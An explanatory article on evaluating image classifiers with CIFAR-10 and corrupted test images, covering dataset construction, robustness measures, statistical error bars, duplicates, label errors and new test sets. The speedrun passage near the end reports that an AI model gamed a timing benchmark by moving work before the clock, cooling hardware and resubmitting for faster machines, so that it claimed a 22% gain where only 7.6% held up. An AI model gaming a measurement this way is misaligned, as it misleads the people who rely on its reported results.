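# Evaluating image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on common image corruptions

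## Image classifiers, CIFAR-10 and corrupted test images

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Researchers compare classifiers by running them on standard sets of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10, which dates from 2009, is one of the most widely used sets and holds 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, added a harder test by writing programs that corrupt standard test photographs with noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage. The corrupted version of CIFAR-10 is called CIFAR-10-C, and that of ImageNet, a much larger collection, is called ImageNet-C.

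A computer represents a CIFAR-10 photograph as a list of 3,072 numbers, which are the red, green and blue values of its 32×32 pixels. A classifier is a function from such a list to a label. Most classifiers run on these tests are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers, often millions. Training means feeding the network labeled photographs and repeatedly changing its adjustable numbers to make the correct labels more probable. The trained network outputs a probability for each class, and its prediction is the most probable class. *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009), the report that introduced CIFAR-10, already scored models this way.

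### Why a test score counts as a forecast

A large network can classify its training photographs correctly by memorising them, so its accuracy on those photographs is poor evidence of how well it will classify others. Researchers therefore train the network on a training set and measure its accuracy on a separate test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes this split as the one simple trick that machine learning depends on.

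The reasoning behind it is the same as in an opinion poll. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, set it out formally. Suppose that some source $\mathcal{D}$ produces photographs $x$ with correct labels $y$. What a user wants to know is the error rate of the classifier $f$ over everything that source could produce:

$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(f) = \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left(f(x) \neq y\right)$$

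Computing $L_{\mathcal{D}}(f)$ exactly would require all the photographs, which nobody has. It can be estimated by counting the mistakes on a test set of $n$ photographs from the same source and dividing by $n$. For large $n$, the estimate will be close to $L_{\mathcal{D}}(f)$. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test photographs, so the margin of error is small. For one network with a measured accuracy of 93.6%, Recht and colleagues give an interval from 93.1% to 94.1%.

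The forecast holds only if the classifier does not depend on the test set and future photographs come from the same source as the test photographs. Recht and colleagues call the first condition "arguably the core assumption underlying machine learning". Researchers weaken this independence whenever they try many designs on the same test photographs and keep the best scorer. A systematic difference between future photographs and the training photographs is called a distribution shift. A classifier trained on sharp daylight pictures faces one when it is used on a foggy road. Fog is also a corruption, meaning a change to the image that keeps the correct label and was not chosen to fool a particular model.

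According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the case for a new machine learning algorithm largely depends on whether it beats the best earlier score on a standard test.

### The making of CIFAR-10

The photographs come from Tiny Images, a collection that researchers at MIT and New York University gathered from the web and published in 2008. Krizhevsky says the work took six months. The researchers searched for every non-abstract noun in WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning, on several search engines, including Google, Flickr and Altavista. They kept roughly the first 3,000 results per noun and shrank every picture to 32×32 pixels. They had about 80 million images after removing exact duplicates and pictures with very large white areas, which tended to be synthetic figures rather than natural images. Krizhevsky reports 79,000 search terms, while Recht and colleagues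 report roughly 75,000.

The noun used to find each image served as its rough label, but many of the images have no clear connection to their noun, or none at all. This hardly mattered for the models Krizhevsky was working on, which learn from unlabelled images. But he also wanted to test whether what they learned helped with recognising objects, and for that he needed reliable labels.

So Krizhevsky, working with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, paid students to clean up a small part of the collection. Each student received one class and looked through all the images found under the class name, and under its hyponyms as well, which are the narrower terms that WordNet lists beneath a word (for "ship" these include cargo ship, ocean liner and frigate). Since the search term already supplied a label, the students only had to reject the wrong pictures. They had four criteria:

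- The class name should be a likely answer to someone asking what is in the picture.
- The picture should look like a photograph, which ruled out line drawings.
- It should contain only one prominent object of the class.
- The object may be partly hidden, or seen from an odd angle, as long as the student can still tell what it is.

In the instruction sheet, the researchers also told the students that wrongly including a picture was worse than wrongly leaving one out, and that they wanted unusual viewpoints and some cluttered backgrounds. Students had to reject a photograph of two equally prominent dogs. These rules probably make CIFAR-10 somewhat easier than a random sample of images from the web, since every picture has one main object that a student could name at 32×32 pixels.

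Krizhevsky paid the labelers by the hour so that they had no reason to rush, and he and his colleagues then checked every label themselves. To find duplicates, they measured the distance between two images as the square root of the sum of squared differences between their pixel values. They set the threshold loosely enough to catch copies re-saved as JPEGs, but some near-duplicates remained, and *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) aimed to remove them. They put 5,000 randomly chosen images from each class into the training set and the remaining 1,000 from each class into the test set.

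The ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, so random guessing would score 10%. The classes do not overlap. "Automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, "truck" covers only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks. CIFAR-10 is named after the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funded the project.

Because the split was random, the training and test photographs come from as close to the same source as possible. That source is unusual. Recht and colleagues traced each CIFAR-10 image to its original search term and found that the most common term in the airplane class was "stealth bomber", with "stealth fighter" third. A high score on CIFAR-10 predicts high accuracy on more images from the same source, but it may not carry over to images from an airport camera.

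Krizhevsky's group made CIFAR-100 by the same method. It has 100 classes, each with 500 training and 100 test images, in 20 groups of five related classes. None of its classes overlaps with CIFAR-10's, and pickup trucks have a separate class. ImageNet is far bigger, with 14 million images in 22 thousand categories according to its website, and is also organised by WordNet. Most research uses a subset of 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. *Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) describes how AlexNet, a network with 60 million parameters from the University of Toronto, revived interest in neural networks through its performance on that subset. AlexNet is also the reference model in Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption scores. Training on CIFAR-10 takes less computation than training on ImageNet, and *Do We Train on Test Data?* attributes CIFAR-10's popularity to its small images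 and manageable size, which make training fast.

### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

In 2020 the creators of Tiny Images took the collection offline permanently after Prabhu and Birhane found racist and misogynistic slurs among its labels. The slurs came from WordNet, because the program that collected the images searched for every noun in it. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 million tiny images data set* reported nearly 2,000 images under a single racial slur. Biderman and Scheirer (2020), in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research*, describe voyeuristic photographs of people who had not consented to them. Prabhu and Birhane objected more broadly that none of the people pictured in the collection had agreed to take part. Its creators had themselves estimated that 23% of the images had people in them.

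The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020) reproduces a statement in which the dataset's creators apologised and blamed the automated collection procedure. They said they would not try to repair the dataset because it held 80 million images, many of them hard for people to recognise at such a small size, and manual inspection could not guarantee the removal of everything offensive. They asked researchers to stop using the dataset and delete their copies.

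CIFAR-10 stayed in use after the retraction of its parent collection. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, the official page, still offered the files for download in March 2026. The UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* entry mentions the retraction and warns that images from the web may contain sensitive information. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) reviewed 56 papers on augmentation, which means training on altered copies of images. CIFAR-10 accounted for 10.31% of the dataset use in those papers, behind ImageNet's 1,000-class subset (18.56%) and CIFAR-100 (11.34%).

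Parts of a withdrawn collection often stay in use like this. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) tracked MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, two collections of pictures of people that their creators withdrew in April 2019. In a sample of about a fifth of the papers citing each collection or datasets derived from it, they still counted 54 and 73 uses, respectively, in papers from 2020, largely through the derived datasets.

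It is debatable how far the objections to Tiny Images extend to CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky's group checked CIFAR-10's 60,000 pictures, so the reason given by Tiny Images' creators, that no one could check 80 million, does not apply. The ten labels are also names of animals and vehicles. The objection about consent still applies to anyone who appears in a picture, and it applies more strongly to CIFAR-100, which has classes for baby, boy, girl, man and woman. Respecting the creators' request also limits testing, because researchers can no longer draw fresh test photographs from Tiny Images, as Recht and colleagues did in 2018.

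### Three kinds of robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test photographs that a classifier labels correctly, or $\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(x)=y)$ in the notation above. "Robustness" is a less precise term. Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguished three meanings of it, which require different tests.

**Corruption robustness** is average accuracy on spoiled photographs. Let $C$ be a collection of corruptions, and let $c(x)$ be the photograph $x$ after corruption $c$. Then (with one misplaced bracket in the printed formula put right) corruption robustness is

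$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left(f(c(x))=y\right)\right]$$

Corruption robustness is a classifier's average accuracy over a set of corruptions, measured by applying each one to the photographs. A classifier that gets 80% right in fog and 60% right under noise has a corruption robustness of 70% if fog and noise are the only corruptions and count equally. The definition weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the real world, but the headline score for ImageNet-C is a plain average over 15 types of corruption. A user whose cameras are in fog every week and never in frost would want different weights.

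**Perturbation robustness** is stability under small changes. Here $\mathcal{E}$ is a collection of slight alterations $\varepsilon$, such as sliding the picture sideways by one pixel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{E}}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left(f(\varepsilon(x))=f(x)\right)\right]$$

The formula compares the prediction for the altered picture with the prediction for the original, without using the correct label $y$. A program that answers "cat" to everything therefore scores 100% for stability while being right about one CIFAR-10 picture in ten, so a stability figure is of little use without an accuracy figure. Stability still matters because, as Hendrycks and Dietterich point out, erratic predictions undermine users' trust.

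**Adversarial robustness** is accuracy in the worst case. An adversary who knows the classifier adds a pattern $\delta$ to the photograph, chosen to cause a mistake, and must keep the size of that pattern below a small budget $b$:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p < b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left(f(x+\delta)=y\right)$$

The subscript $p$ determines how to measure the size of $\delta$. With $p=\infty$, for example, the budget limits the largest change to any single pixel value. In the formula as written, the adversary chooses one pattern and uses it on every photograph. Attacks usually fit a new pattern to each photograph. For those attacks, the matching quantity is the share of photographs that the classifier gets right under every allowed $\delta$. This share is less than or equal to the formula's value.

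A good result on one of these measures does not guarantee a good result on another. An adversarial test covers every pattern within the budget, including ones that would never arise by accident. It does not cover thick fog, which can change nearly every pixel by far more than $b$. A corruption test includes fog but not patterns chosen to fool the classifier. Corruption robustness is more relevant when choosing a classifier for a camera that gets wet and dirty and that nobody is trying to fool.

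### Noise and blur before 2019

Hendrycks and Dietterich summarise earlier tests of neural networks on noisy and blurred images. Dodge and Karam (2017) found that people did better than networks on such images, even after the networks had been fine-tuned (trained further) on the same distortions. Geirhos and colleagues (2017) made a similar comparison with noisy and elastically deformed images. They found that fine-tuning on particular corruptions did not help with others, and that the networks' mistakes followed a different pattern from people's. Vasiljevic and colleagues (2016) studied only blur and found that training on one type was not enough to handle the rest, while training on several types could slightly lower performance.

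These results suggested that adding expected distortions to the training images was unlikely to help much with unexpected ones. They could not be used to rank classifiers, because the studies used different distortions. Hendrycks and Dietterich worried about changing test criteria and cherry-picked results. Both could easily happen when the people proposing a method also choose the distortions used to test it. Speech recognition, by contrast, already had several popular sets of noisy test recordings, the earliest of which Hendrycks and Dietterich cite from 2000. In vision, most robustness research had focused on adversarial robustness, and many papers used "robustness" to mean only that.

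Hendrycks and Dietterich built a fixed set of 75 corruptions, 15 types at five levels of severity, which anyone could download and use to test an already trained classifier. They asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, and to say so clearly if they did. People cope well with kinds of image damage they have never seen before, such as a new Instagram filter, in the paper's example. A test can only measure that ability in a classifier if the classifier wasn't trained on the same kinds of damage.

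## Measuring accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set

Counting how many of the 10,000 test photographs a classifier labels correctly takes seconds, but comparing two classifiers' scores requires knowing how the researchers prepared each one and how much of the difference is due to chance.

### From the training set to a score

CIFAR-10 comes with a training set and a test set but no separate set for tuning, so researchers have to make one. Tuning means choosing the settings that the network doesn't learn, such as the number of epochs (passes through the training photographs) and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the network's adjustable numbers). It is sensible to hold out 5,000 of the 50,000 training photographs, 500 from each class, and compare settings on those. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, say that researchers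 commonly tune on the test set instead and warn that this may inflate scores. Stopping training at whichever epoch scores best on the test set has the same drawback. Once the settings are final, the held-out photographs can go back into the training set for the final training run.

Networks usually train more stably if each colour channel has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so researchers subtract the channel's mean from every pixel value and divide by its standard deviation. In *Efficient Adaptive Ensembling for Image Classification*, Bruno, Moroni and Martinelli (2022) used means of 0.491, 0.482 and 0.447 for red, green and blue, and standard deviations of 0.246, 0.243 and 0.261, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also enlarged every photograph to 256×256 pixels. The test photographs and any corrupted copies need the same preprocessing as the training photographs. Otherwise, a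 mistake in the test program may lower the classifier's measured accuracy.

Data augmentation affects accuracy more than most changes to a network's design do. The standard recipe in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) randomly mirrors training photographs, shifts them by up to two pixels and blanks out a 12-pixel square (a technique called Cutout). Networks trained this way averaged 94.4% accuracy. Without augmentation, the average fell to 87.5%, about the same as when Jordan kept the augmentation but removed 80% of the training photographs. Comparing two network designs therefore reveals little about the designs if they were trained with different augmentation.

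Some researchers also alter the photographs at test time. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, ran each trained network on six versions of every test photograph: the original, two copies shifted diagonally by one pixel, and the mirror images of all three. Using a weighted average of the six outputs as the prediction raised mean accuracy from 93.2% to 94.0%. This practice is legitimate, but scores obtained this way should be compared with each other.

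After settling these details, the researcher trains several networks from different random starting points, runs each on the test set once, and reports the mean accuracy, the standard deviation between runs and the number of runs. Every prediction is also useful to save, because the paired comparison described below requires more than the total number of correct predictions.

### The error bar on a single score

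A measured accuracy of 95.9% would have come out slightly differently on another 10,000 photographs from the same source. If $a$ is the measured accuracy and $n$ the number of test photographs, the typical size of that sampling error, called the standard error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.959\times 0.041}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.0020$$

or 0.20 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval of 95.5% to 96.3%. If researchers could repeat the whole exercise with many fresh test sets, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true accuracy.

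Recht and colleagues give the same interval for Wide ResNet-28-10, a popular network that scored 95.9%. They used the Clopper-Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation in the formula above. The choice of method matters a little more when accuracy is near 100%, because the distribution of a small number of errors is skewed. For a classifier with 40 errors, the simple formula gives 99.48% to 99.72% and Clopper-Pearson gives 99.46% to 99.71%.

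The interval covers only random variation in which photographs ended up in the test set. It leaves out the effects of wrong labels, tuning on the test set and distribution shift, each of which can move a score by more than 0.4 points.

### Comparing two classifiers image by image

Suppose classifier A scores 95.9% and classifier B scores 96.3%. Their separate intervals overlap, and one might conclude that the test can't tell them apart. But both classifiers saw the same photographs, and a photograph that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. A comparison of the totals ignores this. In the following invented example, the totals are the same as above, and the table shows how the answers coincide:

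| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A right | 9,460 | 130 | 9,590 |
| A wrong | 170 | 240 | 410 |
| Total | 9,630 | 370 | 10,000 |

Photographs that both classifiers get right, or both get wrong, don't show which classifier is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the other 300 photographs, of which B alone classifies 170 correctly and A alone classifies 130 correctly. If the classifiers were equally good, each of the 300 would be as likely to be classified correctly by A alone as by B alone, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2.4% of the time.

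The standard error of the difference, calculated from the same counts, is roughly $\sqrt{130+170}/10{,}000$, or 0.17 points, so the 95% interval for B's advantage of 0.4 points runs from about 0.06 to 0.74. If A and B had been tested on two separate sets of 10,000 photographs, the standard error would be 0.27 points and the interval would run from −0.14 to 0.94, which includes zero.

The gain comes from the 240 shared errors. If the two classifiers' errors were independent, they would share only about 15. Real classifiers tend to fail on the same photographs. For example, Jordan trained 60,000 networks with one recipe and found a test photograph that only 36.2% of them got right, although their average accuracy was above 94%. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared networks' mistakes with human judgements of the same images and found that people tended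 to disagree more about the images that networks misclassified.

*From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) reports paired tests on CIFAR-10. ResNet18, a standard network, scored 83.44% when trained from scratch and 85.84% when it started from a version trained on ImageNet, a gain of 2.40 points (95% interval 1.69 to 3.11). FlyVision, a network based on the fruit fly's visual system, scored 0.41 points lower when it started from a version trained on handwritten digits, but the 95% interval for the change was −1.22 to 0.40, so there may have been no real loss. The paper makes several such comparisons, which increases the chance of a false positive, so it raises the p-values with Holm's method, a standard adjustment. A comparison of a new classifier with ten older ones needs a similar adjustment.

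A paired test compares two particular trained networks. Most papers make claims about the recipes used to train them, and supporting those claims requires knowing how much networks from the same recipe differ.

### Luck between training runs

Training starts from random numbers, uses the photographs in random order and augments them at random. A number called the seed controls these choices. Fixing the seed makes a result easier to repeat, but the seed is arbitrary, and another could give a different result. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that changing a single bit in a network's starting values produced as much variation as changing every source of randomness at once. The variation stayed about the same as they increased training from 50 to 2,000 epochs.

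Jordan measured this variation on an unusually large scale, training a small nine-layer ResNet 60,000 times at each of four training lengths. After 64 epochs, the mean accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points between runs. The best run scored 1.4 points higher than the worst, and some seeds reached more than 95%. This difference is large for CIFAR-10, where less than one point separated the two best methods for most of the benchmark's history.

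After 64 epochs of training, the networks that score highest on the test set are hardly any better than the rest, so there is little benefit in keeping the best one. Jordan tested this by splitting the test set into two halves of 5,000 photographs. If some networks really were better, those that did well on the first half should also do well on the second. The top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the single best network on the first half was no better than average.

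What happens instead is close to a set of independent coin tosses. Each test photograph $i$ has its own error rate $\varepsilon_i$, the share of runs that get it wrong. If a network's mistake on one photograph is unrelated to its mistakes on the others, the variance of test accuracy between runs is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

For the 64-epoch recipe, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points in test-set accuracy, and Jordan observed 0.149. Only the small excess can reflect real differences in quality between the networks. From it, Jordan estimated that their true accuracies, over every image the source could produce, have a standard deviation of just 0.033 points.

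Jordan traces these coin tosses to a regularity that earlier researchers had found in repeated training. Among photographs that 30 to 40% of the networks classify as cats, about 30 to 40% really are cats. A training recipe with this property must produce networks that disagree on difficult photographs. Jordan proved that, for two-class tasks where the networks have nearly equal true accuracies, the variance in test accuracy is about the error rate divided by $2n$. A two-class recipe with 2% error on 10,000 photographs should therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points between runs. The formula fitted almost perfectly on 511 two-class tasks that Jordan made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups.

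Reporting the best run is misleading, and the mean is a better figure to report. With a standard deviation of 0.15 points between runs, the best of ten runs will score about 0.23 points above the mean on average, and almost none of that gain will carry over to new photographs.

Jordan also found exceptions. After only four epochs, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, and most of that reflected real differences between networks. The same was true under distribution shift. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated that their true accuracies varied by 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs but by 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same classes. The cause is unknown. Corrupted photographs are also a distribution shift, so one run per method is probably even less adequate for them than for clean photographs.

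The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. Jordan's 2024 paper takes the example of a change that raises mean accuracy by 0.02 points when runs vary by 0.14 points, and finds that confirming it takes 133 runs on average. The calculation, for a one-sided test at the 5% level, is

$$N=\left(\frac{1.645\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2=\left(\frac{1.645\times 0.14}{0.02}\right)^2\approx 133$$

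where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ the gain. For a gain of 0.1 points, six runs would do. Both numbers are on the low side, because they assume that the baseline's mean is already known, and because with exactly $N$ runs a real gain of that size will reach significance only about half the time.

Averaging more runs doesn't remove the error that comes from which photographs happen to be in the test set. Combining Jordan's figures for the 64-epoch recipe with the formula for the standard error gives a 95% interval of about ±0.45 points for a single run, and about ±0.35 points for the average of infinitely many runs on the same 10,000 photographs.

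### Test photographs with near-copies in the training set

Krizhevsky's duplicate check missed some pairs, so a network can classify some test photographs by memorizing their copies in the training set. In *Do We Train on Test Data?*, Barz and Denzler looked for these pairs. Comparing pixels misses cropped, shifted or recoloured copies, so they trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and compared its internal representations of the photographs instead. This gave them the most similar training photograph for every test photograph. One person then checked the pairs, starting with the most similar, and stopped after 20 in a row were clearly different.

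A search for duplicates found 286 test photographs with a near-duplicate in the training set and another 39 duplicates within the test set, together 3.25% of the test set. None was an exact copy. Most came from the same camera shot with different processing, and the rest showed scenes so similar that the difference was hard to spot. Frogs were the most affected class and cats the least. Recht and colleagues mentioned 8% in 2018, so the count probably depends a good deal on how one defines a duplicate.

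The effect on scores is small. A 110-layer ResNet made no errors on the 286 photographs, compared with an error rate of 5.26% on the whole test set. Without those photographs, its error rate would be 5.4% (526 errors on 9,714 images). With ordinary accuracy on the 286, it would have made about 15 errors there, so memorization raised its accuracy on the whole test set by about 0.15 points.

Barz and Denzler also published ciFAIR-10, which keeps the CIFAR-10 training set but replaces the duplicates in the test set with new photographs from Tiny Images. The ResNet's error on it was 5.77%, a rise of 0.51 points. Removing the duplicates explains less than a third of that rise. The rest comes from the roughly 300 replacement photographs, on which the network must have made at least 51 errors, or about one in six. These photographs were evidently harder than the CIFAR-10 average, even though Barz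 and Denzler followed the original labelling instructions and took care to avoid bias. Authors who report a ciFAIR-10 score should therefore not attribute the whole drop in accuracy to memorisation.

Only two of the six networks that Barz and Denzler tested swapped places in the ranking on ciFAIR-10, and their CIFAR-10 accuracies had differed by just 0.01 percentage points, or one photograph. ciFAIR-10 takes no more work to run than CIFAR-10 and is a reasonable second test for any classifier trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. It offers less protection against duplicates for models trained on huge collections of web images, which may include the originals of the test photographs.

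### Wrong and uncertain labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten popular test sets for wrong labels. For CIFAR-10, they trained a network on the training set, then trained it further on parts of the test set and had it classify the remaining parts, so that it never classified a photograph whose label it had just been trained on. An algorithm used these predictions to estimate how often each class gets confused with every other class, and flagged the 275 photographs whose labels looked least plausible.

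Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then looked at each flagged photograph. They could choose the given label, the algorithm's label, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers chose it. By this measure, 54 labels were wrong, or 0.54% of the test set. A majority chose the algorithm's label in 18 of these cases and "neither" in four, while no option had a majority in the other 32. "Wrong" is a strong word for those 32 labels, since many probably belong to photographs that nobody can identify with confidence at 32×32 pixels.

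However, nobody checked the 9,725 photographs that the algorithm didn't flag, so 54 is a lower bound. On ImageNet, the same method found 5.83% wrong labels, about half the roughly 12% that *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports after a re-annotation of the entire validation set. CIFAR-10 has ten clearly separate classes, while many of ImageNet's 1,000 are easy to confuse, so the true figure for CIFAR-10 need not be twice as high, though I would be surprised if it were exactly 54.

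Label errors in the test set could in principle make a worse classifier score higher. The training labels contain the same kinds of mistakes, and Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduce them more often. On the mislabelled test photographs, larger networks were more accurate than smaller ones when scored against the original labels, but less accurate when scored against the corrected labels. CIFAR-10 has too few of these photographs to change the rankings, but if their share of the test set were five percentage points higher, VGG-11 would be more accurate than the larger VGG-19 on the corrected labels.

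A single label also doesn't show how sure people are of it. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 judgements of the CIFAR-10 test photographs from 2,571 people. Each person sorted 200 photographs into the ten classes, with no time limit. An obvious photograph came up every 20 trials, and the researchers excluded the 14 people who got fewer than 75% of these right. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, has about 51 judgements per photograph. For a blurry animal, it might record that 60% of people chose "cat" and 40% chose "dog", while CIFAR-10 only has the label "cat".

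CIFAR-10H makes it possible to check whether a classifier is uncertain about the same photographs as people are, and whether its mistakes are understandable. Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of network on the human judgements and compared them with the same networks trained on single labels. Training on the human judgements raised accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on CIFAR-10 photographs, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on ImageNet photographs of related but different things, such as zebras for "horse". Because the human judgements exist only for the test photographs, they trained on those and tested on the 50,000 training photographs. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10H therefore can't have a valid score on the normal test set.

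### Record scores and the label ceiling

The best method of 2011 classified 80.5% of the CIFAR-10 test set correctly. The best classifier that Recht and colleagues tested for their 2019 paper got 98.4%. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 99.6% for a vision model with seven billion parameters, trained on unlabelled images. Its developers then left the model unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its output. Five other large models in the same comparison scored 99.5%.

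Bruno and colleagues had already reported 99.612% in 2022, with two small networks that each trained on half of the training set and a combining layer on top. I find this result harder to interpret. They got 97.49% when they combined ordinarily trained versions of the same networks in the same way, and it is not obvious why training each network on less data should remove more than four fifths of the errors. Their method also scored only 96.64% with five networks, each trained on a separate and smaller share of the training set.

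The best scores leave about 40 errors. An accuracy of 99.6% corresponds to between 35 and 45 errors, depending on rounding, and 99.612% corresponds to 39. Northcutt and colleagues judged 54 of the test labels wrong, so a classifier with at most 45 errors must agree with at least nine of those labels.

A perfect classifier, one that always saw what most people see, would score roughly 99.62%. It would lose the 22 photographs on which a majority rejected the given label, and if it matched the given label on half of the 32 photographs that divided the workers, it would lose another 16, for a total of 38 errors. The half is a guess, but the best models are clearly at or near the point where a higher score may only mean matching more of the wrong labels. Human accuracy is no longer a useful benchmark either, since the figure Jordan cites, from a 2011 test by Andrej Karpathy, is 94%.

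A model that scores 99.6% classifies only ten more test photographs correctly than one that scores 99.5%. The same models differ more on other test sets. In the *DINOv3* comparison, scores ranged from 90.4% to 96.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 74.1% to 92.0% on a set of aircraft types.

### What the test set is still good for

CIFAR-10 is now most useful for questions that need many training runs. A speed competition has made these runs very short. The goal is to reach 94% test accuracy in the shortest time on one NVIDIA A100, a graphics processor common in data centres. Under the rules in Jordan's 2024 paper, timing starts when the program first gets access to the training data and stops when it has produced its test predictions, and the mean accuracy over repeated runs must be at least 94%. Jordan's program took 3.29 seconds, and versions for 95% and 96% took 10.4 and 46.3 seconds.

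The record has fallen several times since. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a 2026 post by Fulcrum, lists 2.59 seconds for a later version of Jordan's program and 1.98 seconds for one from Hiverge. Fulcrum then gave the Hiverge program to Claude Fable 5, an AI model from Anthropic, which reduced the time to 1.828 seconds. Claude's main idea was to start training on photographs shrunk to 24×24 pixels, which take less computation, and increase them to full size in stages.

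Speed claims seem to need as strict a protocol as accuracy claims. Fulcrum had to correct Fable's timings first, because Fable had moved some of the data preparation to before the clock started, let the processor cool for 60 seconds before each run, and resubmitted programs to try to get a faster machine. Fable measured a 22% improvement, but only 7.6% remained when Fulcrum removed these tricks and ran the program 200 times.

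Fast training lets researchers study questions that require many training runs. The 133 runs from the example above would take 11.1 hours at five minutes each, but only 7.3 minutes with Jordan's program. Jordan cites a study in which researchers trained three million CIFAR-10 networks to learn how individual training photographs affect individual predictions.

Jordan used this speed to test a small change to augmentation. Normally, each image is mirrored at random with even odds in every epoch, so about half the images appear the same way round twice in a row. Jordan alternated the two versions instead, which in one setting lowered the average error from 6.26% to 6.13%. Jordan ran each method 400 times, so the standard error of the difference was about 0.01 points. With only one run of each, a difference of 0.13 points would have been indistinguishable from random variation between runs.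 The change also helped on ImageNet, at least in training runs that used little other augmentation.

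## Testing on newly collected images

Researchers have compared classifiers on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs since 2009, so some of the measured progress could be specific to those photographs. Recht and colleagues checked this by collecting new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Every classifier they tried scored lower on the new images. This is most likely because the new images are harder, and there is little sign that years of tuning had inflated the old scores.

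### How reusing a test set can inflate scores

Repeated testing alone can produce a good score. If 1,000 programs guess at random on a two-class test with 10,000 images, each has a true accuracy of 50%, but the best will score about 51.6% by luck. A researcher could get a higher score by reversing the answers of every program that scored below 50% and then letting all 1,000 vote on each image. The vote would score about 60% on this test set but 50% on any other.

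*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rule that scores for $k$ models on $n$ test images can be off by roughly $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$ if the researcher chose all the models beforehand, but by as much as $\sqrt{k/n}$ if earlier scores guided later choices. Choosing models based on earlier scores is called adaptivity, and the resulting inflation of scores is called adaptive overfitting. Work on CIFAR-10 is adaptive because researchers usually start from designs that scored well in earlier papers. Many also tune directly on the test set, and *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) suggests that researchers with expensive models assume it is reasonable to compare test-tuned models with each other.

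### Three possible sources of a drop

Suppose a classifier has a higher error rate on a new test set $S'$ than on the old one, $S$. Let $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{D}'$ be the sources of the old and new images, and $L$ the error rate. Recht and colleagues split the difference into three parts, which look like this with the signs arranged so that a loss of accuracy is positive:

$$L_{S'}-L_S=\underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}}-L_S)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}}+\underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}'}-L_{\mathcal{D}})}_{\text{distribution gap}}+\underbrace{(L_{S'}-L_{\mathcal{D}'})}_{\text{generalization gap}}$$

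The adaptivity gap is the amount by which tuning has made the old test error too low. The distribution gap is the effect of any systematic difference between the sources, such as harder photographs. The generalization gap is the random sampling error in the new test set, about ±1.2 points for 2,000 images.

One classifier's scores can't separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap. Comparing scores from many classifiers can help, because later designs have been through more rounds of tuning and should have a larger adaptivity gap if there is one.

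### Making CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2

The new CIFAR-10 test set, CIFAR-10.1, comes from Tiny Images, like the original. Recht and colleagues traced each CIFAR-10 photograph to its search term, then matched the proportions of the 25 most common terms in each class when building the new set. Together, these terms cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10. For example, photographs found with "tabby cat" make up 1.78% of both test sets.

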